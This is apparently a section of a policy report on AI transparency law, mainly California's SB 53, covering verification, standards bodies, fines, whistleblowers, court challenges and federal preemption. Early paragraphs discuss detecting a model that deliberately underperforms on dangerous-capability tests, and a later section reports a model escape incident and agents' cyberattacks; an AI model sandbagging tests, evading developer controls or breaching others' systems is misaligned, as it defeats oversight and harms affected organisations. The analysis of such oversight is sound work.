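Patterns in a model's answers could help reveal distortions that a single score hides. A model that had memorised a test might do as well on the hardest questions as on the easiest, while one that was deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities might fail easy questions but answer some harder ones correctly. Neither pattern would be proof. Researchers would also have to judge difficulty from the results of similar models, because models and people often struggle with different questions. Developers could not safely publish detailed answers about biological weapons, but they could show them to a regulator or auditor.

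Bunching is the least practical check now, because there are too few narrow passes like xAI's to form a pattern. Suppose scores within two points of a limit would normally fall on either side equally often, but gaming puts 80% of them on the favourable side. A researcher would need about 20 such scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even then, the cause might be innocent. A developer may keep improving a model's safety until it passes and then release it, which would also produce many scores just inside the limit. To find out, a researcher would have to test the released model on questions the developer's engineers had not seen.

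## Proposals for stronger reporting duties and the objections to them

Most of these checks require records that AI developers do not have to show to anyone. State officials, members of Congress, advocacy groups and OpenAI have proposed duties that would make developers disclose more of them. They disagree about who should write the rules, who should read the reports, and whether California's present law is a good starting point.

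### Is disclosure a good enough start?

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues from November 2026, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better laws. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

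Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. Under the act, nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their commitments, no standard defines how good the commitments must be, and no official has emergency powers. ARI also worries that a federal copy of the act would be hard to update. A developer could publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, which Zhu's proposed list of changes would expose but not prevent.

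SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a developer whose framework promises to reduce a risk it has found must do so. ARI goes too far in saying that the act never requires this.

The two sides disagree about verification. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify developers' claims, while ARI finds no systematic way to do so. ARI's reading is closer to the text of SB 53, which gives California no power to inspect a developer or test a model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* likewise concludes that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions".

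Weak verification also undermines the argument that reports give legislators useful evidence. If developers choose which results to disclose and nobody checks them, legislators will learn mainly what developers want them to know. The confidential incident reports may add little because the act defines an incident narrowly.

### Standards from outside the developer

A stricter law could set minimum content for developers' summaries of risk assessments, such as a list of every test with its score and results showing how well the safeguards worked. This would add little work if developers already had the results. Deciding who should write the rules and keep them current would be harder.

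One model is accounting, where American listed companies cannot choose their own way of calculating profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission has legal authority over accounting rules, but since 1973 it has relied on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, to set them. Compulsory fees on listed companies fund the board, so no company can threaten to stop funding it.

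ARI wants federal agencies to set standards for AI in a similarly formal way, starting from the best of developers' existing commitments. But AI safety researchers have no common unit for measuring danger that is equivalent to money in accounting.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to work out the technical rules. Each developer would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators. Competition among them would reward cheaper and better methods. The government could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes.

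Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government checking regulators' results. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes. Checking results is much harder for catastrophes, since a lax regulator and a strict one might both go years without one.

Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised California on a set of recommendations released in November 2026. Under the proposals, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed private organisations would turn the standards into test procedures (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). To keep these organisations independent, the state might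 assign them to developers itself (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

All this would need new legislation. In September Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. A developer that gets an audit voluntarily may be able to use it in its defence if sued over harm from its model.

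Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that fixed standards would lock in immature science. Developers would have to keep running the tests experts favoured when the standard was written, even after better ones appeared. Ball advised the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, which has a stake in the question, but recent experience supports his argument. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of whether its models could work independently had become too easy to be informative, so a law prescribing those tests would have quickly gone out of date.

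The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to the September laws on similar grounds. It said California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe particular tests. A duty to list every test, including those with bad results, would remain useful as the tests changed. An agency could revise more detailed rules as the science improved, but SB 53 makes that difficult. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version removed the attorney general's power to make rules. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law.

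### Models in training and internal use

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the act to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models evading the developer's own controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

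Several news outlets called this a reversal. OpenAI had warned Newsom in a 2025 letter about the cost of fragmented state rules, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that the letter did not name SB 53.

OpenAI's proposal would fill only part of the gap that the break-in exposed. Monitoring would help a developer notice an escape, but the developer might still have no duty to tell the state unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

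The legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, and SB 53 has not been amended. In September Newsom signed an executive order that asked experts to consider making loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The November recommendations would widen incident reporting and shorten the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has told CalMatters he will move quickly on incident reporting.

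The recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report could have used that figure to judge what the company said about the pace of its research.

Monitoring and security during training can be expensive. OpenAI said that its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and computing power, and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, said that such costs could create a "moat" around OpenAI by burdening newer competitors, but that the protections might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

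The moat argument applies less to reporting than to security. SB 53's heavier duties cover only frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million at the low end. If one of these developers had to buy two audits a year at that price, it would spend less than 0.4% of its revenue, although that might still hurt a company that was losing money.

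Smaller companies would face a much greater burden if California required all frontier developers to monitor training as OpenAI suggests. Exempting them would leave a different gap, because a model's ability to break into computers does not depend on its developer's revenue.

### Full reports for government, shorter ones for the public

A two-tier system would give officials the full evidence and the public a shorter version, without the details that could help criminals or competitors. The European Code already works this way. Under California's November recommendations, the licensed testing organisations would give regulators unredacted findings.

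This would address much of the objection about trade secrets and security, but a government archive of developers' weaknesses and research methods would be an attractive new target for spies. Officials and advisers also change jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California report and write the Carnegie one, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Governments would also have to pay for people who can understand the reports. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. The centre would oversee compulsory audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

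If the public version contained too little detail, outsiders could not tell whether a silent regulator had found nothing wrong or had ignored what it found. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a partial remedy. The public version could list the kinds of evidence that officials had seen but readers had not, and include a statement of whether the conclusions depended on that evidence.

### Larger penalties and smaller promises

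California's maximum fine is $1 million whether a company has $1 billion in revenue or $20 billion. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so the total would grow with the length of the breach but not with the size of the company. The European Union's maximum fine increases with the size of the company.

| Maximum fine for one violation | Developer with $1 billion in yearly revenue | Developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue |
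|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million (0.1% of revenue) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, if the violation lasts 30 days | $30 million (3%) | $30 million (0.15%) |
| European Union | $30 million (3%) | $600 million (3%) |

A large fine gives a developer more reason to keep its safety commitments, but it also discourages the developer from making them. Suppose a specific commitment is worth $2 million to a developer because it reassures customers, and the developer has a 5% chance of breaking it by mistake. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $50,000, so the developer should make the commitment. With a maximum of $600 million, the expected penalty could reach $30 million, and the developer would do better not to make the commitment.

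Anthropic and OpenAI have already made weaker commitments in their legal frameworks than in their voluntary ones, even though California's fines are small. Without a legal minimum, higher fines might mostly lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. Legislators could limit how far developers weaken their commitments by setting a minimum that every large developer must commit to. They could then reserve the largest fines for false statements and breaches of the minimum, and set smaller fines for breaking promises that go beyond it.

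Prosecutors can also use other laws. The week California released its recommendations, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. CalMatters does not mention any claim under SB 53.

### Protecting people who report from inside

If a developer skips a promised test, its staff may be the only people who know. SB 53 protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, and lets them sue if the developer retaliates, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not all reports of dangers that are legal.

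Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors, including the outside testers developers hire, and to former employees, who often speak more freely after they leave.

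Extending whistleblower protection to more people would cost developers much less than extra tests or audits. Developers might worry about disgruntled staff revealing trade secrets, but the law can limit protection to reports made to officials or through internal channels. A more basic weakness is that employees can report only what they see, so whistleblowing cannot replace routine checks.

### Can a state make a developer speak?

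The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force companies to speak, but courts give states more freedom to make companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. Developers could challenge stronger reporting duties under the First Amendment, as xAI has already done with another California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

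In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit against it continues. Bernal reasoned that the training data summaries the law requires help people decide which AI model to use or trust, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI also claimed that the law would expose trade secrets, but it argued in general terms and did not show what was distinctive about its own data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

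The ruling found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and left open whether the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the company's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

A victory for California would not necessarily protect laws that require safety reports. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material, because the rule required them to express opinions on a contested subject. Those assessments went to the state, not the public, so a reporting law might still be blocked even if it keeps the reports confidential.

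A law that required developers to list all the tests they ran and the results would be easier to defend in court than one that required them to say how likely a catastrophe is or whether a risk is acceptable, because such judgments look more like opinions than facts. Requiring the list would also be less likely to lock in immature science.

### The federal position in December 2026

No federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

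In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The administration has also opposed individual bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February it told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate.

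Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies build AI. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The act would rule out most of the reporting duties California is considering.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

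Technology companies want a single national rulebook, arguing that differing definitions and duties raise their costs. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA, using its own assumptions, attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little evidence of what safety reports from a few large developers would cost. The three state laws on frontier AI already follow a common template.

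Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, which makes a law that only cancels state rules less likely. But Trump could veto a stricter bill, and Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. At a panel on 1 December, a Republican state legislator from Utah, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

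If Congress let stricter state laws stand, courts might have to decide which laws are stricter. A state could require fuller reports than the federal government but impose smaller fines, and developers would have reason to argue that its law was weaker.
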